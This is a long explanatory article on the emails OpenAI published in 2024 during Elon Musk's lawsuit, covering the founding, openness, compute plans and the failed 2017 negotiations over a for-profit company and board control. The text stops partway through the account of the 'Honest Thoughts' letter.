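# The Elon Musk emails that OpenAI published in 2024

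## The lawsuit and the two posts

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, helped start it as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it a little over $44 million, and left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued, claiming that OpenAI had taken his money as a charity and was turning itself into an ordinary business. OpenAI responded in court, and in March and December 2024 it also published old emails and messages on its website to argue that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit OpenAI. The jury's verdict, in May 2026, depended on whether Musk had sued in time.

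### The people and the company

According to Musk's (2024) *Complaint*, the filing that opened the lawsuit, Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, when he approached Musk in 2015 with a plan for a nonprofit AI laboratory. The two men co-chaired the board, according to *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2024) in the Los Angeles Times, and Altman became chief executive in 2019. Greg Brockman was OpenAI's chief technology officer and later its president, and Ilya Sutskever came from Google to be chief scientist. In a later court filing, OpenAI (2025) named these four as the people who launched the laboratory and put Musk's pledge at $1 billion, of which he gave less than a twentieth.

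Shivon Zilis appears in the 2017 correspondence as the liaison between Musk and OpenAI, passing on what each side thought of the other's proposals. She later joined OpenAI's board. By November 2024 she was suing OpenAI alongside Musk, and LatestLY described her that month as an executive of Neuralink, his brain-implant company.

OpenAI changed its legal structure twice. It began as a Delaware nonprofit on 8 December 2015. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so it can accept gifts but cannot sell a stake in itself. Under its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person". In March 2019 it announced a capped-profit company, a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control in which investors could earn returns only up to a limit. In October 2025, after both posts, it replaced that arm with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter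 also names a public purpose. This restructuring was still a plan when Musk asked a court to stop it. At that stage, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would hold "a significant stake" in the new corporation.

### The first complaint and the March post

Musk filed his first complaint in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court, on 29 February 2024. (Some news reports date the suit to March, but the clerk's stamp has the February date.) He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaking what he called the "Founding Agreement". Musk alleged that the three men had agreed that the laboratory would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity, and that it would make its technology open source unless safety weighed against doing so. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

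There is no standalone document called the Founding Agreement. Musk said it was recorded in the certificate of incorporation, among other places. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers later observed that, apart from emails, there was no contract or gift document with terms and conditions. The evidence for any promises Musk and the others had made to each other therefore lay largely in their correspondence, and both sides had copies.

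OpenAI was the first to use its copies of the emails, publishing *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the March post, on 5 March 2024, five days after the complaint. The post carries the names of five co-founders (Brockman, Sutskever, John Schulman, Altman and Wojciech Zaremba) and of the company. Sutskever's name drew attention because he had voted to remove Altman as chief executive the previous November and then recanted. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, treated the post as his return to public view.

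The five founders said they would ask the court to dismiss every claim, and gave their own account of the history. They realized in early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. This would take billions of dollars a year, which none of them thought a nonprofit could raise. Later that year, Musk agreed with them that the next step was a for-profit company. They wrote that he also understood that OpenAI's mission did not require it to open-source AGI. They put Musk's total donations at less than $45 million and other donors' at more than $90 million.

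Four emails came with the post:

- On 22 November 2015 Musk told Brockman to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion instead of $100 million, and offered to cover whatever others did not provide.
- On 2 January 2016 Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and Musk answered "Yup".
- In early February 2018 Musk forwarded someone else's suggestion that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and called it "exactly right".
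- On 26 December 2018, ten months after leaving, Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

None of the emails published in March 2024 dates from 2017, the year that matters most to OpenAI's case. The founders asserted that Musk had wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive that year, that he had withheld funding during the talks, and that the investor Reid Hoffman had stepped in to cover salaries. They gave no footnotes for these claims. The February 2018 email lends some support, since Musk favours a tie to Tesla, a for-profit company. But it was written after the talks had failed and gives none of their terms, so readers in March 2024 had only OpenAI's account of them.

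OpenAI had also explained Musk's departure differently at the time. Its February 2018 blog post, which the Los Angeles Times quoted, cited a "potential future conflict" because Tesla was recruiting AI researchers for its self-driving cars. Both explanations can be true, but only the later one includes a fight over control.

Musk replied the next day on X, his social media platform. "Change your name," he wrote, and some hours later he added, "To ClosedAI and I will drop the lawsuit." *OpenAI says Musk agreed the ChatGPT maker should become a for-profit company* (Chan, 2024), an Associated Press report, covered the exchange and attributed the main claim to OpenAI. Metz and Ghaffary went further in Bloomberg, writing that OpenAI used Musk's own emails to show that he had backed its for-profit plans. Both reports slightly overstated what the emails show. Chan wrote that in the emails Musk and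 OpenAI's leaders discussed a for-profit and failed to agree on terms, but the founders describe that failure in their own text, not in any of the four emails.

On 11 March, OpenAI added a note to the post saying that it wanted the court to assign the case to dedicated case management because the claims involved AI technology and spanned almost a decade. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI said in its first court response that it feared Musk was after its technical secrets. A plaintiff can demand the other side's internal documents through discovery, and OpenAI asked the judge to supervise any such demands closely. *Fortune* predicted that more embarrassing emails would emerge.

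### The second suit and Musk's own release of emails

The emails did not come from the state case, which Musk withdrew on 11 June 2024, just before a scheduled hearing (ABC News, *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation*). He withdrew it "without prejudice", which left him free to sue again (Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, 2024).

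He did so on 5 August 2024, in the federal court for northern California. The new suit made fifteen claims and led with fraud instead of breach of contract. The second *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) called the case "a textbook tale of altruism versus greed". It alleged that Altman and Brockman had manipulated Musk into co-founding a nonprofit they did not mean to keep as one, and that the charitable talk was "the hook for Altman's long con". The change of theory made the old emails more useful to OpenAI. Musk could argue that OpenAI had broken a promise whatever he had once proposed, but it was harder to argue that he had been duped by a secret for-profit plan if he had been negotiating one himself.

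On 14 November 2024 Musk amended the complaint, which grew from 83 pages to 107 and from fifteen claims to 26, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The plaintiffs in *Verified First Amended Complaint* were now Musk, Zilis and xAI, the AI company Musk had founded in 2023. The new defendants included Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both companies. OpenAI rejected the claims the next day and gave reporters a link to a collection of emails that it said showed Musk had earlier supported a for-profit.

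This time Musk had released emails too, as exhibits to his filing. They included the 2015 messages in which he and Altman first discussed the laboratory, and Business Insider's *Read the casual emails between Elon Musk and Sam Altman* (2024) brought them to a general audience within two days. The judge later reviewed the emails Musk relied on. In June 2015 Altman described a nonprofit whose technology would serve "the good of the world", and Musk answered "Agree on all". In April 2016 Musk wrote that OpenAI existed so that no one company or person would control AI. There were also two exchanges from August and September 2017 in which Musk lost patience with the others' plans for a new company.

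Like OpenAI with its four, Musk chose these emails deliberately, to show that he had given money because of a promise. Still, the release made part of the missing 2017 record public a month before OpenAI published its own version, and some reporters drew a conclusion from the court emails that suited neither party especially well. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* found that the dispute centered on a power struggle over who would be chief executive.

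Most people who read the correspondence today probably do so in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. It combines the court release with the emails from both of OpenAI's posts and arranges them by date, starting with Altman's message to Musk of 25 May 2015. This order is easy to read, but readers can easily forget that two opponents selected the emails at three different points in the lawsuit.

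### The injunction request and the December post

According to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Seeks To Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Bid*, the press reported in September 2024 that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit benefit corporation. On 29 November, Musk tried to prevent this by asking for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a party from acting until the case is decided. Judges rarely grant these, because they must decide before trial, on limited evidence. The person asking must usually show that he is likely to win the case, that he would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that the order would serve the public.

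In *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Musk and Zilis (2024) asked the court to bar OpenAI from converting the nonprofit into a for-profit or moving its important assets out. They also asked it to forbid overlapping boards with Microsoft, deals that kept investors away from competitors such as xAI, and contracts in which any defendant had a material financial interest.

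The request about conversion rested on the idea of a charitable trust. When someone gives property to a charity for a stated purpose, the law can treat the charity as holding that property in trust, with a duty to use it only for that purpose. If Musk's donations had created such a trust, OpenAI could not simply transfer what they had paid for to a business. His main exhibit was an email of 20 September 2017, in which he told the others to start something of their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He argued that they then gave him a firm commitment, and that he donated at least another $10,275,000 because of it.

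Two weeks later, on 13 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, the December post. No individual signed it. Sutskever, who co-wrote the March post, had by then left to start a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI called Musk's latest filing his "fourth attempt in less than a year to reframe his claims". It did not list the four, but the two complaints, the amended complaint and the injunction request make four. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Musk Backed For-Profit Plan Before Trying to Stop It* (2024) also described the post as a response to the injunction request.

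The December post is much longer than the March one. Its timeline has twelve entries, from November 2015, when Musk questioned the nonprofit structure, to March 2023, when he founded xAI. Under the entries OpenAI reproduced eleven email threads, three text-message conversations and several company records. The post's main claim is that Musk "not only wanted, but actually created, a for-profit" in 2017, and walked away when he did not get majority equity and full control. OpenAI now included material it had left out in March: Musk's email about the composition of the board, the messages about his share of the equity, the letter in which Sutskever and Brockman objected to his terms, and the registration of a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., dated 15 September 2017. The thread with the objections also contains Musk's reply of 20 September, so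 both sides were now using the same email, in court or in public, to support opposite conclusions.

All three text conversations are private exchanges with Zilis, who was suing OpenAI when it published them. Two are Brockman's from 2017, and one is Altman's from 2022. OpenAI blacked out names and whole passages in many of the documents without saying why. OpenAI's word is still the only evidence for a few claims, including its account of Musk's farewell meeting with staff in February 2018 and its report that in 2019 he asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

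The first press reports broadly accepted OpenAI's account. Bloomberg Law described messages "indicating" that Musk had originally supported a more traditional corporate structure. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk's emails* called the post more evidence that he had wanted a for-profit with himself as chief executive, and added that it was "pretty clear what OpenAI is trying to do here".

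## What the emails show about OpenAI's early strategy

### The founding and the $1 billion

The first email in Musk's court exhibits is one Altman sent him on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the researchers would earn what start-up employees earn. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

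Google was the obvious rival because in 2014 it had bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded and runs. In November 2015 Musk proposed calling the new laboratory "Freemind", since it would make AI freely available to everyone, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of the trial exhibits, includes that email. The founders' own plans still gave a few people a lot of power. In June 2015 Altman had proposed a governing group made up of himself, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, who would decide when it was unclear what would be good for the world.

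Musk's $1 billion email of 22 November 2015, which OpenAI released with the March post, is also partly about Google. In the body of the post, OpenAI quoted Musk as wanting a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless", and replaced the rest of the sentence with an ellipsis. In the attached copy, which the GitHub user sdan (2024) transcribed within a day, the sentence continues "relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". OpenAI also cut the words "This is real", which came just after the $1 billion figure. Those words show that Musk was making a commitment, and without them "I think we should say" could be read as advice about publicity, so the cut favoured Musk if anything.

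By OpenAI's figures, donations from Musk and everyone else came to about $135 million, much closer to the original $100 million than to the billion that Musk wanted to announce. Taken literally, his offer to cover whatever others did not provide would have cost him more than $850 million on top of what he gave. But the email has no schedule, and he left the board a little over two years later. He had also told Altman in October 2015 that governance was "critical", because he did not want to pay for something that went the wrong way. The shortfall therefore does not show that Musk missed a payment he had agreed to make.

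### Openness

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Hassabis wrote to Musk to argue against open-sourcing AI, that is, publishing the work for anyone to use. OpenAI blacked out his name when it released the exchange in March 2024, but the copy from the 2026 trial includes it. Internal Tech Emails (2026), a newsletter that reprints company correspondence from public records, published that copy in August.

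Hassabis emailed Musk about the interviews that Musk, Altman and others had been giving. He wrote that open source was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and that there were good arguments that it made things more dangerous. He linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

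The essay deals with a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it so fast that nobody has time to correct a mistake or catch up. In his reply, Sutskever worried about what would follow if a hard takeoff happened and a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one. If a careful laboratory had published everything, someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware could take its work, leave out the safety measures and finish first. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* included this fear.

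Sutskever did not dispute the argument, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI came nearer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". In the body of its March post, OpenAI ended the quotation there with an ellipsis. Sutskever had added in parentheses that "sharing everything is definitely the right strategy" in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to the whole message five minutes later.

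The attached copy kept the parenthesis, which appears in sdan's transcript, and reporters found it the same week. So OpenAI did not hide the words, but people who read only the main text missed the one place where Sutskever explained why OpenAI was sharing its work. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* based its criticism on the parenthesis, concluding that openness had been "more of a recruiting tactic than a dedication to open source".

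OpenAI's reading has fair support, some of it from emails that Musk released. In March 2016, a fact checker for the magazine *Wired* sent Brockman questions, and he showed Musk a draft answer. It said that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. "Sounds good," Musk wrote. The founders were prepared to tell a journalist that the openness might end. Musk had also treated OpenAI's public message as a recruiting tool. While drafting the launch announcement with Altman in December 2015, he wrote that its "whole point" was "to attract top talent".

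The draft for *Wired* is also the critics' best evidence. In it, Brockman said OpenAI shared research because doing so would do the world the most good. He did not mention hiring, which Sutskever had privately given as the reason two months earlier. Both motives may have been sincere, but OpenAI gave the public only the more flattering one.

The exchange is weaker evidence against Musk's lawsuit than OpenAI suggested. The agreement that Musk alleged had an exception for safety, and Hassabis and Sutskever were writing about safety. Musk could say "Yup" to that and still object to a company keeping its models closed in order to sell them. TheWrap similarly wrote that OpenAI might be holding back its largest GPT models because it believed AGI was close, or might be using that as an excuse to keep its research proprietary.

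### Compute

The emails about compute, which OpenAI released in its December post, record a change of mind. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Sutskever that he was surprised progress was taking so long, since linking many neural networks sounded like most of the answer. He also thought DeepMind's chance of success might pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever replied that the field lacked key ideas, and that ideas came from top people. He thought large computer clusters were well worth having, but wrote that "they play a less important role". He acknowledged that computers might also be too slow, but said nobody could tell.

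By 12 June 2017 Sutskever was telling Musk that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". He explained that a laboratory can use a cluster to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment fast. Until recently only the first had been practical, because nobody could get hundreds of processors to work efficiently on a single experiment. Google's huge clusters therefore let it run more experiments but not larger ones, and a university group could keep up. Then several research groups worked out how to combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) on one run, so an experiment could be 100 times bigger and take about as long as before. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

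His example was OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2. Each experiment on the simple one-against-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and the full five-against-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk answered the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

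A month later, on 12 July, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a plan under the title "The business of building AGI". He still thought several key ideas were missing. What had changed was his view of how people find them. Breakthroughs, he wrote, had come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose the thread if they wait longer. Faster hardware lets them try bigger models in that time, and he expected the right algorithms to turn up once the hardware was good enough, much as physicists need a large enough particle accelerator. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600. The plan had these main parts:

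- OpenAI would go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million to buy them and $5–6 million to run them over the next year.
- Its staff would grow from 55 to 80 by January 2018, 120 by January 2019 and 200 by January 2020.
- It would try to get exclusive access to the chips of Cerebras, a start-up whose design Sutskever considered far ahead of everyone else's, if the company's claims held up.
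- Hardware spending would rise exponentially each year, but he had "reason to believe" that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

That last figure, for all the hardware needed to reach AGI, is no more than the $10 billion Microsoft later agreed to invest in OpenAI in a single deal, as TheWrap reported.

Sutskever's timing was also optimistic. He expected AI to have solved robotics "completely" within three years, and thought AGI possible in six to eight years, or between 2023 and 2025. He promised that by the end of August OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer, but it did not.

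These emails only partly support what OpenAI has said about them. In the March post the founders wrote that they realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars *per year*. The messages in the December post date from June and July, and they give $10 billion as an upper limit for the whole project. The earliest email in either post with the phrase "billions per year" is Musk's, from December 2018. The GPUs in the July plan would have cost $17–18 million in the first year, a little less than Musk was giving at the time (his usual donation was $5 million a quarter, according to The Verge). But the sums were growing quickly. By late August Brockman and Sutskever were telling Zilis that the data center alone would cost about $100 million, and a budget that has to grow exponentially will eventually be too much for donors.

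Neither side has said much about the plan's hardware goal. In July 2017, Sutskever wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage," though in January 2016 the bad case he described was an unscrupulous person with overwhelming hardware. The goal is defensible if OpenAI would use the advantage well, but it differs greatly from Musk's hope, in April 2016, that no one company would control AI.

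### Brockman's three stages

Nine days after Sutskever's plan, Musk forwarded a New York Times article about China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and said "the path must be" an AI research nonprofit through the end of 2017, then a for-profit doing AI research and hardware from 2018, and then a government project at an undecided date.

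This email exchange is one of OpenAI's better pieces of evidence. Brockman proposed a for-profit to Musk in a dated email, and Musk replied that he had "a tentative game plan" of his own and wanted to talk at the weekend. Musk did not object, but he did not say what his plan was, and the for-profit idea in this exchange was Brockman's.

OpenAI reproduced the thread in its December post but quoted only the second stage in its commentary. The third stage is at least as surprising, because the company would end as a government project instead of continuing to raise money from investors. This recalls the Manhattan Project, which Altman mentioned in his first message. It is hard to say what Brockman had in mind, because OpenAI blacked out the passage that follows the list.

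China was the immediate worry here, but the second stage included hardware because of Google. In his July plan, Sutskever had discussed a chip that could put OpenAI "on an almost equal footing with Google on compute", and he thought the Cerebras design was even better.

### Brockman's plan of January 2018

The for-profit talks failed in September 2017, and OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that night with a three-year plan, which OpenAI published in the December post.

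He wanted to build custom AI hardware, a "massive" data center and the best software team in the field. The staff would grow from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 100 by the end of 2018, 300 by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020. Six months earlier, Sutskever had aimed for only 200 by January 2020.

Brockman then wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, OpenAI should try its "best to remain a non-profit", because its duty was to humanity. It should also do more on safety than the "fig leaf" that Musk had seen at other institutions. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He borrowed the Cold War slogan "better red than dead", which meant that Communist rule was better than nuclear war. His point was that OpenAI should not risk destroying the world in a close race. He also wrote that OpenAI should give governments advice they could trust,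 and "be perceived as" a place that was good for the research community.

Brockman was writing privately to Musk, who wanted OpenAI to move faster, yet he argued for spending more on safety and for being willing to lose. This is evidence that he was sincere, although a cynical reader could point to the words "tool" and "perceived", as well as to "for recruitment purposes" two years earlier. His forecast is harder to defend. He believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. He gave no reasons for this in the released text, and the problem was still unsolved when the three years ended in January 2021.

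OpenAI's commentary in the December post quotes Brockman's call for "a major expansion" but leaves out his wish to remain a nonprofit, which appears in the full email below it. The omission was convenient for OpenAI, which was then defending its planned restructuring. In the same email, Brockman described the difficulty of doing both, writing that rich people had an appetite for donating to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investing in it. OpenAI announced the capped-profit company fourteen months after the email.

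### The race with DeepMind

Musk felt the rivalry with DeepMind most strongly. In February 2016, in an exchange about salaries, he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* includes this email and many more in its survey of what the court documents say about Hassabis. In another message that year, Musk compared DeepMind to a team in the Super Bowl and OpenAI to one in the Puppy Bowl, according to AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent free in Elon Musk's head*. Brockman testified at the trial that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis, and recalled Musk asking at a dinner, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" The emails support Brockman's account, although he was a defendant and had good reason to make Musk look obsessive.

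The fear also affected what Musk thought of the nonprofit. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink that OpenAI might not catch up with DeepMind, and that setting it up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". The Verge lists this statement among the trial exhibits. It came seven months before Brockman's three stages, so it helps OpenAI more than several of the emails the company published in 2024.

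OpenAI's two posts show the rivalry with Google but not how personal it was. In December 2018 Musk wrote that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis", and OpenAI blacked out the name both times it published the email. It left the name in elsewhere in the December post, so its redaction policy is unclear. The trial documents show that in February 2018 Zilis urged Musk to find a way to "slow Demis down", and that Musk doubted he could do so "in a meaningful way".

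The worry about DeepMind continued after Musk left. In October 2020 Altman wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", in a message that Internal Tech Emails also reprinted. Google did have a large lead. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015. The case against Hassabis himself is much weaker. Musk claimed in his emails that Hassabis wanted one mind to rule the world but gave no evidence, and the only message from Hassabis in OpenAI's posts is a warning about safety.

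Commentators concerned with AI safety have written less about the strategy than about the people. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* focused on Brockman and Sutskever's doubts about Altman's motives in 2017. Some people who worry about AI risk made a more basic criticism when they discussed the emails online. They argued that the founders knew AI was dangerous and joined the race hoping to steer it, which gave DeepMind its first serious competitor and made everyone go faster. Another reader complained that the founders never seemed to discuss such questions seriously. Someone replied that this was overstated, since Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and had both met Bostrom in 2015. In his first message to Musk, Altman asked whether humanity could stop developing AI, but he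 dismissed the idea in a sentence.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI whom Musk had hired for Tesla, made nearly the same criticism at the time. In January 2018 he warned Musk that a lab that couldn't compete with Google but kept publishing its research "might in fact be making things worse", since Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. Musk made a broader concession in July 2026, when he told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's hold on AI and that this may have sped up the race he wanted to slow down, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He had lost the trial two months earlier and owned a competitor, so he had other reasons to regret OpenAI.

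## The 2017 talks about a for-profit company, and Musk's departure

### Musk's first doubts about the nonprofit

The earliest evidence in the December post that Musk wanted a for-profit is an email he sent on 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch. Altman had just told him the laboratory would be a Delaware nonprofit. Musk answered that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company whose shareholders can share in its profits.

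In its commentary, OpenAI joined those two remarks with an ellipsis, which cut out Musk's reason. The researchers would draw a salary from the nonprofit but hold stock in Y Combinator, and he thought this muddied their incentives. He suggested a company to fix this but doesn't seem to have pressed the idea. Eighteen days later he sent Altman a draft announcement for a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". At the 2026 trial, he said he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit "and I chose not to" (Quartz, 2026). The earlier email shows that he had no objection in principle to a company beside the charity, but not that he wanted one.

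The subject came up again on 13 July 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever met Musk to suggest merging with a hardware start-up. That evening Brockman texted Zilis that the talk had turned to structure, and that Musk had said a nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. This account is secondhand, but Brockman wrote it within hours, to Musk's own liaison, more than six years before anyone sued. He also mentioned in the text that Musk, despite his doubts about the nonprofit, was going to Sun Valley to ask someone to donate to it. OpenAI left that detail out of its commentary.

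A week later Sutskever sent Musk a progress report whose next steps included "Designing the for-profit structure" and negotiating a merger with Cerebras. OpenAI did not publish this email, which comes from the court release in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. It helps OpenAI as much as anything in the December post, because it shows that Sutskever told Musk about the plan in writing.

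On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota 2. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," Musk wrote that night. "This is the triggering event." He did not name the step, but Brockman told the jury that Musk had said earlier that a major public achievement would mean "time to create a for-profit", according to The News International's *Musk vs OpenAI*. Brockman was a defendant and had a stake in the case, but given the July messages, it is hard to think of another step Musk could have meant.

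### The equity

By OpenAI's account, six weeks of negotiation followed. Brockman testified that the other founders proposed equal shares in August. He said Musk replied "I decline", stormed around the table, picked up a painting of a Tesla that Sutskever had brought as a present, and walked out. Brockman said he had thought Musk was going to hit him.

Notes that Zilis sent Musk on 28 August confirm the disagreement but not the scene. She wrote that Brockman was still "anchored on equal split" and that she thought he was wrong. She listed what would satisfy him and Sutskever, including a stake for each of them only slightly larger than a tenth of Musk's. They would accept Musk having nearly full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. They insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that power would be spread out after two or three years, so that no one person controlled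 AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

The figure of 50 to 60% comes from a text conversation between Brockman and Zilis on 4 September, in which one of them wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". OpenAI attributes the line to Zilis, while *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman. OpenAI is probably right, because the writer also referred to "your overrule provision", and Zilis's notes from the week before indicate that the overrule was Brockman and Sutskever's idea. The attribution matters less than it did in 2024, because Musk has since testified that he sought a majority stake, as Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*.

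OpenAI also says that on one call Musk said he did not care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. It published no record of the call in the December post.

### The board

Musk set out his terms for the board in an email to Sutskever at 12:40 a.m. on 13 September (OpenAI dates it to the 12th). Holders of common stock would elect three directors, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. The first round of investors, in which Musk would hold a supermajority, would appoint "four (not three)". Other investors and independent directors would join later, until the board had twelve members or, more probably, sixteen. Adding or removing a director would need the agreement of all but one of the existing directors.

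| Directors on the board | Share held by Musk's four seats | Votes needed to add or remove a director |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 |
| 12 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 15 |

The fourth seat would have given Musk a four-to-three majority over the three founders. Under the version that Zilis and Brockman had discussed on 4 September, he would have received three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was more, and three seats would only have tied him with the founders. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

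A single new director would have ended that majority, but six of the seven directors had to approve any addition, so at least three of Musk's four appointees had to vote yes. If two of them refused, the board would stay at seven for as long as Musk liked. The rule also protected the other three directors, since any two of them could stop Musk from adding an ally or removing one of them from the board. It didn't protect them on ordinary business, where four votes would presumably beat three. Growing to sixteen meant finding nine more directors, each with near-unanimous support. Musk's "quickly" was therefore a prediction, and he could block the appointments it depended on.

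"Absolute control" is still too strong for these terms. Musk could not have packed the board by himself, and he wrote that if everyone they had invited onto it opposed the founders, "we should probably lose", which suggests he was not planning to rule indefinitely. OpenAI had used a more accurate phrase, "initial board control", in its March post. In December it changed this to "absolute control" and quoted Musk's sentence only as far as "initial control of the company", leaving out the part about this changing.

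The argument at trial was about whether anyone could have relied on those words. Musk told the jury that since he was supplying almost all the money, "it seems like initial control would make sense" (Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*). He said his share would have shrunk as new investors came in, as it had at Tesla, where he went from a majority to about 15%. Musk still runs Tesla, so the comparison is not very reassuring. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, and that when the others asked what would happen if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) has the fullest report of this testimony. The September email supports Altman on the contract to the extent that it gives no date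 or event at which Musk's control would end and does not include the "ironclad" guarantee from Zilis's notes.

### The company registered on 15 September

Two days after the board email, Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered the new company as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI says he did so on Musk's instructions, and cites the registration to support its claim that Musk "actually created" a for-profit.

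That is literally true, but OpenAI published only the registration and a tax report, and nothing to show that the company ever had staff, money or technology. Nobody had agreed final terms either, since Brockman and Sutskever were still considering their "final commitment" four days later. The registration is good evidence that Musk was serious about a for-profit, but he was not acting alone or in secret. Call notes that OpenAI released in 2026 show Brockman and Sutskever planning the company with him. The title of the December post, "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit", is fair, but a title saying that they all wanted one would have been fairer.

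### "Honest Thoughts"

On the afternoon of 20 September, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman a letter from himself and Brockman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". Sutskever and Brockman had been close to accepting the deal the day before. They admitted that they had kept their worries to themselves because they were afraid of losing both partners.

Their main worry was that, if the company succeeded, its structure would give Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them that he did not want this, but also that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he insisted he hated being one. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, so threatening to leave would give them little power. They told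 Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis might create, and that they did not want to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

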